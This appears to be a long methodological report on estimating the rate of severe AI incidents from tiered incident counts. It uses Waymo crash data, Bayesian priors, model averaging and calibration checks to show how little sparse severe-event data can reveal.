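Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from the human benchmark. Rear-end crashes account for 48% of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) and 17% of the benchmark's, while intersection crashes account for 8% of Waymo's and 39% of the benchmark's. In the human data, there are 0.34 airbag crashes for each injury crash in rear-end collisions and 0.60 at intersections, so Waymo's most common type of injury crash tends to be less violent.

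*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes involving automated driving systems from all operators with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Waymo's cars account for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in this comparison, so it mostly describes that fleet. The share of automated-vehicle crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end collisions, the automated vehicle hit the car in front about once for every eight times another car hit it from behind, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

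Many of these cars are also empty, and Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. Someone was injured in 14% of the crashes with an empty car, 44% of those with a passenger, and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars reduces the gap in injury share between driverless and human-driven cars by about 42%. Occupied cars may drive at different times and on different routes from empty ones, so empty seats may not account for all of that reduction.

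Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars do not explain most of the fall in injuries, but it does not explain why serious injuries fell further. Empty cars remove potential victims from both minor and serious crashes, so they could raise or lower the ratio between the two.

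Part of the difference may come from how the two tiers are measured. Waymo (2025) counts a crash as an injury crash if its report to the regulator alleges any injury, but as a serious crash only once a police report confirms it. Until then, the case's status is "unknown". If late reports confirmed two more serious crashes, Waymo's share would rise from 1.6% to 2.7%.

### How much weight to give the human ratio

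An analyst need not choose between the human share and Waymo's own. A beta prior centred on the human share, updated with Waymo's crashes, gives a compromise that depends on the prior's strength. With a strength of 50 crashes, the June figures give

(0.057 × 50 + 3) / (50 + 183) ≈ 2.5%

The next table compares this with a prior worth 500 crashes and with the two extremes. The last column multiplies each June share by Waymo's injury rate of about 67 crashes per 100 million miles.

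| Source of the serious share | Through March | Through June | Serious crashes expected in the next 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes only | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| Human prior worth 50 crashes | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| Human prior worth 500 crashes | 4.9% | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| Human share only | 5.8% | 5.7% | 3.8 |

Partial pooling across cities would suggest a prior worth about 500 crashes. Among human drivers, the share of injury crashes that are serious is 5.1% in Phoenix, 5.8% in San Francisco, 6.0% in Los Angeles, 5.2% in Austin and 3.4% in Atlanta. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread as these five shares has a strength of about 460 crashes. For human drivers, this share is more stable across cities than the rate of injury crashes per mile, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

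The five shares are evidence of how the ratio varies between places when people drive, but not of how it changes when software drives, so it would be a mistake to treat Waymo as a sixth city of human drivers. The change from human to software driving needs its own prior, which a cautious analyst would make much wider than the prior for variation between cities.

Waymo's record favours the weaker prior by a factor of about five. The probability of exactly three serious crashes among 183 was about 5% under that prior and 1% under the stronger one. The latest three months added little evidence. Waymo drove another 50.7 million miles and had about 27 more injury crashes, none of them serious. The weaker prior, updated through March, gave that outcome a probability of nearly one half, and the stronger one gave it about one quarter.

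Waymo includes deaths in its most severe category but does not report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers. To estimate its rate of fatal crashes from the three serious ones, an analyst would need another ratio, of fatal to serious crashes, and the ratio for human drivers might again not apply to Waymo.

### Five tiers and four links

Most AI incident data resemble that last step more than the earlier ones, because the tiers we care about most have no incidents. Suppose we want to estimate the yearly rate of tier 5 incidents from five years of data, in which 900 incidents reach at least tier 1, 90 reach tier 2, six reach tier 3, and none reaches tier 4 or 5.

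One analyst applies the ratio from the first step, where a tenth of tier 1 incidents reached tier 2, to all four steps. A second thinks the nearest evidence is best and applies the ratio from the last observed step, 6/90, to the two steps above it. Another sees that the ratio fell from 0.1 to 0.067 between the first step and the second, and expects it to keep falling by a third at each step, to 0.044 and then 0.030. A fourth doubts that tier 5 incidents develop from lesser ones at all, and uses the weak expert prior from the previous section, equivalent to half an event in ten years.

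| Link | Calculation | Tier 5 incidents per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio of 0.1 | 900 × 0.1⁴ / 5 | 0.018 | 56 years |
| Constant ratio of 6/90 above tier 3 | 6 × (6/90)² / 5 | 0.0053 | 188 years |
| Ratio falls by a third at each step | 6 × 0.044 × 0.030 / 5 | 0.0016 | 630 years |
| Separate source with the weak expert prior | 0.5 / (10 + 5) | 0.033 | 30 years |

The highest estimate is 21 times the lowest. Small choices within a link also change the estimate. If the first analyst applied the ratio of 0.1 to the six incidents in tier 3 instead of the 900 in tier 1, the estimate would fall from 0.018 to 0.012, because the constant ratio predicts nine incidents in tier 3 and only six occurred. The fourth analyst's estimate leaves out escalation. Adding any one of the other three estimates to it would give a total between 0.035 and 0.051.

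### Why the counts cannot settle the choice

The analyst can compare the links by calculating how probable the record is under each. All four links fit the first step equally well, so only the later steps affect the comparison. The separate-source model needs an assumption about the lower tiers, and here it uses the ratio of 6/90 up to tier 4.

| Link | Six of 90 reach tier 3 | None of six reaches tier 4 | No separate tier 5 event in five years | Relative likelihood |
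|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio of 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.53 | – | 0.37 |
| Constant ratio of 6/90 above tier 3 | 0.166 | 0.66 | – | 0.87 |
| Ratio falls by a third at each step | 0.166 | 0.76 | – | 1.00 |
| Separate source | 0.166 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The record is 2.7 times as probable under the best-fitting link as under the worst. By a common convention, a factor below three is hardly worth mentioning. The factor of 2.7 also overstates the evidence, because three of the links use a ratio of 6/90, which was calculated from the same record and so fits that step as well as any ratio could. If the true ratio were 0.1, six or fewer of the 90 incidents would reach tier 3 about 19% of the time.

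The reason is easiest to see in the formula for an escalation chain. With r₁ as the rate of tier 1 incidents and q₁ to q₄ as the escalation probabilities, the probability of the record is

P(900 | r₁) × P(90 | 900, q₁) × P(6 | 90, q₂) × (1 − q₃)⁶

The likelihood does not depend on the last escalation probability, q₄, because no incident reached tier 4. The posterior for q₄ is therefore the same as its prior unless the model ties q₄ to the other steps. The only data on the third probability, q₃, are six incidents that stopped at tier 3. They rule out values above about 39% with 95% confidence, which is consistent with all the links in the table.

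Statisticians call a quantity identified if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine its value. Enough tier 1 incidents would determine r₁, and also q₁ if the analyst knew how many reached tier 2. No number of them would determine q₄, so tier 1 data leave it unidentified. A hierarchical model can still produce a narrow posterior for q₄ by assuming that it resembles q₁ and q₂, but the narrowness then comes from that assumption.

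#### More minor incidents, more confidence in the wrong place

With a constant ratio of 0.1, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating that ratio from 90 incidents out of 900. The calculation applies the ratio four times, so any error in it compounds. The 95% interval for the tier 5 rate runs from about 0.008 to 0.040 a year, which includes the separate-source estimate of 0.033.

Now suppose the analyst obtains ten times as much exposure for the two lowest tiers, with 9,000 incidents in tier 1 and 900 in tier 2, but no more information about the higher tiers. The interval narrows to between 0.014 and 0.023, and the separate-source estimate now lies well outside it. This appears to rule out a separate source of catastrophes, but the new incidents are not evidence about whether one exists. They only make the analyst more certain of the ratio between tiers, and it is still uncertain whether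 that ratio applies to tier 5.

Evidence about which link to choose accumulates slowly. An analyst would need about 50 tier 3 incidents, with no escalations to tier 4, to favour an escalation probability of 0.044 over one of 0.1 by a factor of 20. At six tier 3 incidents every five years, that would take about 42 years.

#### When the lowest tier changes its definition

A model that starts from the most common incidents is also affected by changes in what counts as an incident. In June 2025, the US regulator stopped requiring companies to report every automated-vehicle crash with any property damage. According to Waymo (2025), companies must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 in damage, involves only one vehicle, or involves the automated vehicle striking something. Waymo stopped comparing its total of minor crashes with that of human drivers, because no data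 on human drivers follow the same rule.

Such a change could remove many records, since 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as one mile per hour. If a new rule removed 40% of the tier 1 incidents from the invented record and left everything else alone, 540 would remain. The ratio between the first two tiers would rise from 0.1 to 0.167, and the constant-ratio estimate for tier 5 would become

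540 × 0.167⁴ / 5 ≈ 0.083 a year

This figure is 4.6 times the earlier one, although no system has become more dangerous. The estimates that start from tier 3, with a ratio of 6/90, and from the separate source would not change. That is a practical reason to start as high on the scale as the counts allow, even if it means using fewer incidents.

### What speaks for each link

A constant ratio is easy to explain and to check at the observed steps. It makes sense when severe and minor incidents have the same causes and differ mainly by luck. The human serious share barely changes between cities with very different injury rates, which suggests that this can be roughly true. But that evidence compares places at one step of the scale. A constant ratio across steps is a stronger assumption, and it depends on where the boundaries between tiers are drawn. In Heinrich's figures for workplace accidents,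 the ratio at the second step was almost three times the ratio at the first.

Using only the last observed ratio avoids relying on tier 1, where reporting is poorest and incidents are least like catastrophes, but it leaves a small sample. Six incidents out of 90 are consistent with a true ratio between about 2.5% and 14%. Because the calculation uses the ratio twice, the estimate for tier 5 could be anything from 0.0008 to 0.024 a year, even assuming the ratio stays constant.

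Falling ratios are plausible where people build stronger safeguards against worse outcomes. A company might let an AI agent delete a test file without asking but require two approvals before it touches a production database. Waymo's record is roughly consistent with this, since its advantage over human drivers is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general. However, any two unequal ratios can be read as a trend, and the fall from 0.1 to 0.067 could easily be chance. Extending that fall makes the estimate less than a third of the one with a constant ratio of 6/90, even though the record gives hardly any evidence of a trend. This link deserves the closest scrutiny because its low estimate suits an analyst who wants to reassure people.

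#### Thresholds as a separate source

The argument for a separate source is mostly theoretical. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives one version of it, using a branch of mathematics that studies sudden jumps. A parameter α, which might stand for computing resources or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random. As long as α stays below a critical value α_c, the system remains in a safe state and the loss is zero or small. Once α passes that value, the system jumps to a different state and the loss Y can be enormous. The probability of a loss larger than y is then

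P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is the distance past the threshold at which the loss reaches y. If η(y) is close to zero for large losses, the chance of a catastrophe is nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold.

In a world like this, minor incidents would be a very poor guide. Suppose α is drawn anew each year from a normal distribution. If its average is two standard deviations below the threshold, the chance of crossing is 2.3% a year. At three standard deviations, it is 0.13%. These two cases span nearly the same range as the four links, but most years in both bring the same small losses. An analyst would have to measure α itself, as Perrier recommends.

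The model shows that such a system is possible, but not that AI systems behave this way. Perrier uses no incident data and leaves open what α would represent. The main result also does not cover the paper's own power-law example, because it requires η(y) to shrink towards zero as losses grow, and in the example η(y) grows with the loss. The largest losses in that example require α to go far beyond the threshold, so they are rarer than the crossing itself.

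The main weakness of assuming a separate source is that the source's rate comes from experts. The strong expert prior from the previous section would give 0.048 a year instead of 0.033. The main strength is that an analyst who assumes this link won't take a reduction in minor incidents as evidence that catastrophes are less likely.

### Averaging over the links

Bayesian model averaging treats the link itself as an unknown. The analyst gives each link a prior probability and updates it in the usual way:

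weight of a link ∝ prior probability × probability of the record

With a prior probability of 25% each, the four links end up with weights of 13%, 29%, 34% and 24%, in the order the tables list them. The weighted average of their estimates is 0.012 tier 5 incidents a year, or about one every 81 years.

The average has an advantage over any single link because it includes possibilities that the record doesn't rule out. However, it depends heavily on the prior probability of one link, the separate source. That link has 24% of the weight but contributes 65% of the average, because its estimate is much higher than most of the others.

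| Prior probability of a separate source | Weight after seeing the record | Average tier 5 rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.007 |
| 25% | 24% | 0.012 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.019 |

The first two columns are almost equal because five years of data barely change the analyst's opinion about the links. Analysts will keep their initial view of whether a separate source is likely.

Equal prior probabilities are not neutral either. Three of the four links are versions of escalation, so giving each link a 25% probability gives escalation 75%. An analyst who first divided the probability equally between escalation and a separate source would get 0.019 instead of 0.012. Adding a fifth link very similar to one of the others would shift the average again. It is better to group similar links first and assign probabilities to the groups, ideally before looking at what each link implies.

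#### Letting the unseen ratios vary

The analyst can also replace the list of links with a continuous range, keeping 6/90 as the typical ratio but letting each unseen ratio vary randomly around it, with a standard deviation of τ on the natural log scale. Two steps are unseen, so the logarithm of the tier 5 rate has a standard deviation of √2 × τ. The result below assumes that the tier 3 rate and the typical ratio are known, and ignores the weak evidence from the six incidents that stopped at tier 3.

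| τ | 95% range for the tier 5 rate per year | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 to 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.0003 to 0.085 | 0.014 |

With τ = 1, the range covers all four of the earlier estimates. A single range is tidier than a list, and the analyst no longer has to decide whether ratios are constant or falling. But the two observed ratios give almost no information about τ, so the analyst has to assume a spread instead of a link.

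Jang (2026) met this difficulty with cities instead of severity tiers in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The model partially pools 648 Waymo crashes from four metropolitan areas to predict the crash rate in cities where Waymo has not yet driven. With a default prior for the spread between cities, a half-normal with a scale of 1, the predictions for new cities covered several orders of magnitude, so Jang reduced the scale to 0.5 to make them more useful.

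The tighter prior may be sensible for cities, where human crash rates give some idea of how much risk can vary. There is no similar guide for escalation to catastrophe, so an analyst who narrows the prior because the interval looks too wide is removing uncertainty without evidence. In the same study, Jang also tried a more elaborate link that let similar cities influence each other more than dissimilar ones, and calculated that the benefit would become detectable at about 12 cities. A scale with five severity tiers has only four steps, far fewer than the number of cities needed to justify that link.

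### Reporting a range

Instead of averaging, the analyst can report all four estimates, which range from 0.0016 to 0.033 a year. This doesn't require assigning probabilities to the links, and readers can see which assumption produces which figure. But each end of the range depends on the most extreme link that anyone thought to include, and the range doesn't show whether the ends are as credible as the middle.

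The disagreement matters more for some decisions than for others. If a regulator tolerates one tier 5 incident every ten years, or 0.1 a year, all four estimates are well below the limit and the choice of link makes little difference. If the limit is one per century, only the estimates from the constant ratio of 0.1 and the separate source exceed it. Further analysis of the same 900 incidents would not resolve that disagreement.

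All four point estimates are below a limit of one severe incident every 20 years (0.05 per year), but the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is 22% under the separate source and below 1% under the constant ratio of 0.1. Averaged over the links, that chance is about 5% if the separate source has a prior probability of 25%, and 11% if it has 50%. A regulator could reasonably accept a 5% risk and reject an 11% risk, so the report should give the estimate under each link alongside the average and state the prior probabilities used.

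Evidence from outside the counts can sometimes narrow the range. Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it took the role of the other driver. These results bear directly on the most severe tier, for which the road counts do not yet give a clear estimate. However, Waymo ran the test itself, and the simulations covered only crashes that humans had already had. They therefore could not include fatal crashes of a kind that only software would cause, which belong to the separate source.

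## How can the model be tested when severe events are so few?

Several tests can find mistakes in a model of severe AI incidents, but none can confirm its estimate for a tier that has no events. Most check the calculations, the fit to the lower tiers or the influence of the prior. Only severe incidents, or a very long time without any, can test the estimated rate directly.

### Simulated data with known rates

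An analyst can choose the true rates, simulate incident counts from them and see whether the fitting procedure recovers the rates. A single simulation is not enough. A correct 95% interval misses the truth one time in 20, while faulty code that makes every interval ten times too wide will almost always include it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore repeat the exercise many times:

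1. Draw a set of true rates from the prior.
2. Simulate incident counts from those rates.
3. Fit the model to the counts and draw a sample of rates from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the sampled rates lie below the true one.

If the code is correct, the true rate is equally likely to have any rank among the sampled rates. If the true rate ranks near the middle too often, the posteriors are too wide. If it ranks near both ends too often, they are too narrow, and if it ranks near one end too often, the estimates are biased.

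*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) explains that the same ranks can be used to check whether intervals contain the true rate as often as they should. The check takes a fair number of simulations, because in 100 of them, correct 95% intervals could contain the true rate from about 90 to 99 times. In 1,000, the range is about 936 to 963.

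The original method cannot detect code that ignores the data and returns the prior, because the true rates and the sampled rates then come from the same distribution. The analyst might not notice this fault by eye in a severe tier with no incidents, where the correct posterior is also close to the prior. Modrák and colleagues solve this by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood. The true rate tends to make the simulated counts more probable than a random draw from the prior does, so code that ignores the data produces lopsided ranks.

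Intervals that pass are right on average over the prior, but not for every true rate. For example, the weak expert prior from the earlier sections is worth half an event in ten years. If the true rate is 0.2 severe incidents a year, there is a 37% chance that five years will pass without one, and the 95% interval will then end at 0.17 and miss the true rate. An analyst should also run simulations at fixed high rates, because those are the rates a regulator would worry about.

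Simulation can't show whether the model resembles the world if the simulated incidents follow the same link between tiers that the model assumes, as they usually do. Simulating with one link and fitting another is more informative. In the five-tier example with ten times as many minor incidents, the constant-ratio link gave an interval of 0.014 to 0.023 tier 5 incidents a year. If tier 5 incidents came from a separate source at a rate of 0.033 a year, intervals like this would miss the true rate almost every time.

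### Comparing simulated counts with the real ones

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws rates from the posterior, simulates a new record from each draw, and compares the real record with the simulated ones. If the real record would be unusual among them, the model has failed to describe some aspect of the data, according to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020).

The check provides very little information about a tier with no observed incidents. The table shows the results of the check for the four links from the previous section. The calculations in the first three rows leave out the uncertainty in the estimated rate.

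| Link | Tier 5 incidents per year | Chance that simulated tier 5 is empty for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio of 0.1 | 0.018 | 91% |
| Constant ratio of 6/90 above tier 3 | 0.0053 | 97% |
| Ratio falls by a third at each step | 0.0016 | 99% |
| Separate source with the weak expert prior | 0.033 | 87% |

All four pass easily. By the rule of three, a tier with no incidents would count against a model only if it predicted about three or more in those five years.

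Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, point out that a model with a free parameter for a proportion will match that proportion automatically. A model that estimates a separate fraction for each severity tier will therefore reproduce the tier totals, including those for tiers with many incidents, even if it is wrong about everything else. A better check uses something the model did not fit directly, such as the totals for each year or for a product type the model doesn't distinguish.

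The model can also be tested on how incidents are spread across products. For small counts like these, Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a rootogram, which plots how many products had no incidents, one incident, two and so on. Its vertical axis has a square-root scale, so the rare high counts remain visible.

#### Using the same data twice

In the invented record of 20 products from the section on partial pooling, one product had five incidents in two years and no other had more than two. The fitted hierarchical model gives a 30% chance that at least one of 20 new products has five or more, so it seems to fit, but this result depends heavily on including the worst product in the fit. When the model is refitted without that product, the estimated spread between products is zero and the chance falls to 2.6%. The 2.6% figure is somewhat too low, because removing the worst product also lowers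 the average rate.

Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, found that using the same data to fit and check a model can hide clearly wrong assumptions about how groups vary. A small p-value from such a check is still good evidence that the model is wrong, but a value such as 0.4 does not show that it is right. They prefer to remove the test statistic's information from the data before calculating the posterior.

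Other statisticians disagreed about how serious this is. One *Comment* (2007) argued that the p-value is useful simply as the probability that new data would be more extreme than the real data, and that simulating new groups is a good check. Another *Comment* (2007) accepted that the usual checks rarely detect a wrong model and suggested cross-validation, which means testing the model on data left out of the fit.

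### Holding out a severity tier

The data the analyst leaves out determine what the test measures. Liu and Rue (2022), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, use the example of school grades. Leaving out one pupil tests whether a model can predict the grades of a new pupil in a class already in the data. Predicting grades in a new class is harder, and testing that requires leaving out a whole class. Similarly, leaving out one month's severe incidents only tests whether the model can predict them from other months' severe incidents. To test the link between tiers, the analyst has to leave out every count in the highest tier that has incidents and predict those counts from the tiers below.

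In the five-tier record, an analyst can test the model by hiding the six incidents that reached tier 3 and predicting their number from the two lower tiers. The ratio between those tiers is 0.1, so the constant-ratio link predicts that nine of the 90 tier 2 incidents reached tier 3, with a 95% range of about four to 15. The actual count of six is within that range, but it would also be consistent with a ratio of 0.067. To have an 80% chance of telling the two ratios apart, an analyst would need about 570 tier 2 incidents, or 32 years of data at the current rate.

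This kind of test can clearly reject a link. For example, the human ratio predicted ten serious crashes for Waymo, but there were three. Passing at one step doesn't show that the link holds at the next, since the same ratio had correctly predicted Waymo's airbag crashes. Holding out a tier also can't test the steps above the most severe tier with incidents.

Hiding the whole severe tier doesn't work for the model with correlated effects. In that model, the typical severe rate does not depend on the minor incidents, so the estimate of that rate would just be the prior. The analyst can instead hide the severe counts of a few products at a time and predict them from those products' minor incidents. This tests whether the model identifies the more dangerous products, but it requires severe incidents in the remaining products.

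### When the data contradict the prior

A prior-data conflict occurs when the prior gives most of its probability to rates that make the observed data surprising. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) tests for this by calculating the probability of each possible count under the prior. The p-value is the total probability of all counts no more likely than the observed one. In the paper's example, the prior for the probability of success had a mean of 0.2, but nine of ten trials succeeded, and the p-value was about 0.0001.

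The next table applies the test to the two expert priors from the earlier sections. Both have a mean of 0.05 severe incidents a year, but the weak prior carries as much weight as ten years of data and the strong prior as much as 100 years.

| Severe incidents in five years | p-value, weak prior | p-value, strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

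Two incidents would contradict either prior at the usual 5% level. If the true rate were 0.5 a year, ten times what the experts expect, there would be a 71% chance of at least two incidents in five years, so the check would probably reveal the mistake. If the true rate were only three times what they expect, the chance would be 17%. The check can never show that these experts are too pessimistic, because they already consider zero the most likely count.

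The same method works for escalation probabilities. The Beta(2, 38) prior has a mean of 5% and gives a 2.3% chance that three or more of ten moderate incidents become severe. If that happened, the analyst would have good reason to question the prior.

Evans and Moshonov advise checking the model for the data before checking the prior, because an error in that model can look like a conflict between the prior and the data. Suppose three severe incidents all came from the same fault in one AI model. The experts may have been right about how often such faults occur, and the error may instead lie in the Poisson model's assumption that incidents are independent. Collecting more data would not correct that assumption, although it would eventually outweigh a bad prior.

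For severe incidents, "eventually" could mean more than a century under the strong prior. An expert might also object that a prior states a belief and does not have to agree with the data. Evans and Moshonov accept that the expert may keep the prior, but they think others who use the results should know about the conflict.

Later methods are designed to make the check depend less on the analyst's choices. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) proposes measuring how far the data move the posterior from the prior, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a summary of the data.

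### Strengthening and weakening the prior

A sensitivity check shows how much an estimate depends on the prior and how much on the data. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens it, and a power below 1 weakens it. For a gamma prior with shape a and rate b, the new values are

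shape = αa − α + 1

rate = αb

Raising a Poisson likelihood to the power α has the same effect as multiplying both the number of events and the exposure by α. The table shows the estimated rate of severe incidents after five years without one.

| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| Prior weakened (α = 0.8) | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| Prior strengthened (α = 1.25) | 0.021 | 0.046 |
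| Likelihood weakened (α = 0.8) | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Likelihood strengthened (α = 1.25) | 0.031 | 0.047 |

With the weak prior, the estimate responds much more to changes in the prior than to changes in the likelihood. According to Kallioinen and colleagues, this means the data contain little information compared with the prior. They give a similar example, in which a researcher believes an event happens once in 1,000 cases and has seen none in 100 cases.

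When the prior and the data conflict, by contrast, strengthening the prior moves the estimate one way and strengthening the likelihood moves it the other. If three severe incidents had occurred in the five years, the estimate under the strong prior would be 0.076 a year. Strengthening the prior to α = 1.25 would lower it to 0.069, and strengthening the likelihood by the same amount would raise it to 0.082.

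The estimates in the strong prior's column hardly change, which could give a false impression of robustness. The posterior's standard deviation is more informative, since it falls by 31% when the power of the prior doubles but by only 5% when the power of the likelihood doubles. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore measure the distance between whole distributions. Their suggested threshold for concern corresponds roughly to a shift of 0.3 standard deviations each time the power doubles.

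Scaling a prior mostly changes its spread, so it cannot show what would happen if the central value were very different. An analyst who suspects that the experts' average of 0.05 is wrong can only see how this affects the results by running the model with other averages.

The check can also approve a model that has the wrong link between tiers. If the model assumes a constant ratio, the 900 incidents in the lower tiers almost entirely determine the estimate for tier 5. Strengthening the likelihood then makes that estimate more precise and changing the prior has little effect, just as in a model with plenty of data. But neither change tests the assumption that the ratio stays constant. Scaling each tier's likelihood separately and varying the link itself would be more informative.

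Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior until the check's warnings disappear. One of their examples is a model that predicts body fat from body measurements. They first gave the effect of every measurement the same prior, and the check showed that it was unintentionally narrow for wrist size. When they replaced it with priors scaled to each measurement, the estimated effect of wrist size changed from −1.45 to −1.86. They add that a prior based on real knowledge might have been worth keeping despite the warning.

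### Forecasts of incident counts

Another way to test a model is to fit it to earlier years and compare its predictions with what happened next. A forecast from January 2026 did this for the AI Incident Database. It used Poisson regression to model the yearly number of incidents, with a change in trend around 2021 and extra weight on recent years. A separate model divided each total among types of risk, such as misuse and misinformation. The forecast was that the yearly number would be six to 11 times as high by 2030, which implies growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years.

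The backtests covered 2022 to 2024 and compared the model with a simple baseline that extended the recent average. The model did much better than the baseline in 2024, when incidents surged, but did not outperform it every year. This is modest support, because three years are few and the forecasters used the backtest errors to set the width of their prediction ranges. Those ranges still need to be tested on later years.

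Early figures fit the forecast. The database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, a rate of about 590 a year, compared with 233 incidents in 2024. That is growth of roughly 60% a year, although some of the new entries may describe older incidents.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projects the monthly number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor. It applies exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, to monthly counts up to October 2024. The worst case is more than 2,500 a month by 2030, the average case is about 1,000, and in the best case the number falls below its level when the projections were made. The monitor grew by roughly 600 to 700 entries a month between late May and November 2026, which doesn't rule out any of the three. The paper also gives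 no probability for each scenario, so it is hard to say what result would count against the projections.

Both forecasts are of recorded incidents, so they could be right because journalists report more. Neither predicts severity. A severity model could be backtested the same way, but the result would be almost meaningless for the top tier. Three years without a tier 5 incident would be only 1.1 times as probable under the lowest of the four estimates in the earlier table as under the highest.

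### How little a quiet period can show

Suppose one analyst thinks catastrophes happen at a rate of 0.01 a year and another thinks the rate is 0.001. Under the Poisson model, the probability of T years without a catastrophe is exp(−0.01T) for the first analyst and exp(−0.001T) for the second. The quiet years therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of

exp(−0.001T) / exp(−0.01T) = exp(0.009T)

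The last column shows the result for someone who began by considering the two rates equally likely.

| Years without a catastrophe | Factor in favour of the lower rate | Probability of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 333 | 20 | 95% |

Reaching a Bayes factor of 20, which is fairly strong evidence, takes ln(20)/0.009, or about 333, years without a severe event. Ten such years change the probability by only two percentage points.

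A catastrophe would be much more informative. At any given moment, one is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so a catastrophe in the first few years would favour that rate by nearly ten to one. About 256 quiet years would cancel out this evidence. But if labelling errors also produced one false catastrophe per century, a recorded catastrophe would favour the higher rate by less than two to one until someone confirmed that it was real.

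These figures assume constant exposure. If AI use doubled every year and the risk per unit of use stayed the same, exposure would add up to 333 years' worth at the initial level in about eight and a half years. Eight and a half years without a catastrophe would then be as informative as the 333 in the table. But the expected number of catastrophes per year would also double annually, and if the higher rate were correct, that much exposure would produce more than three catastrophes on average.
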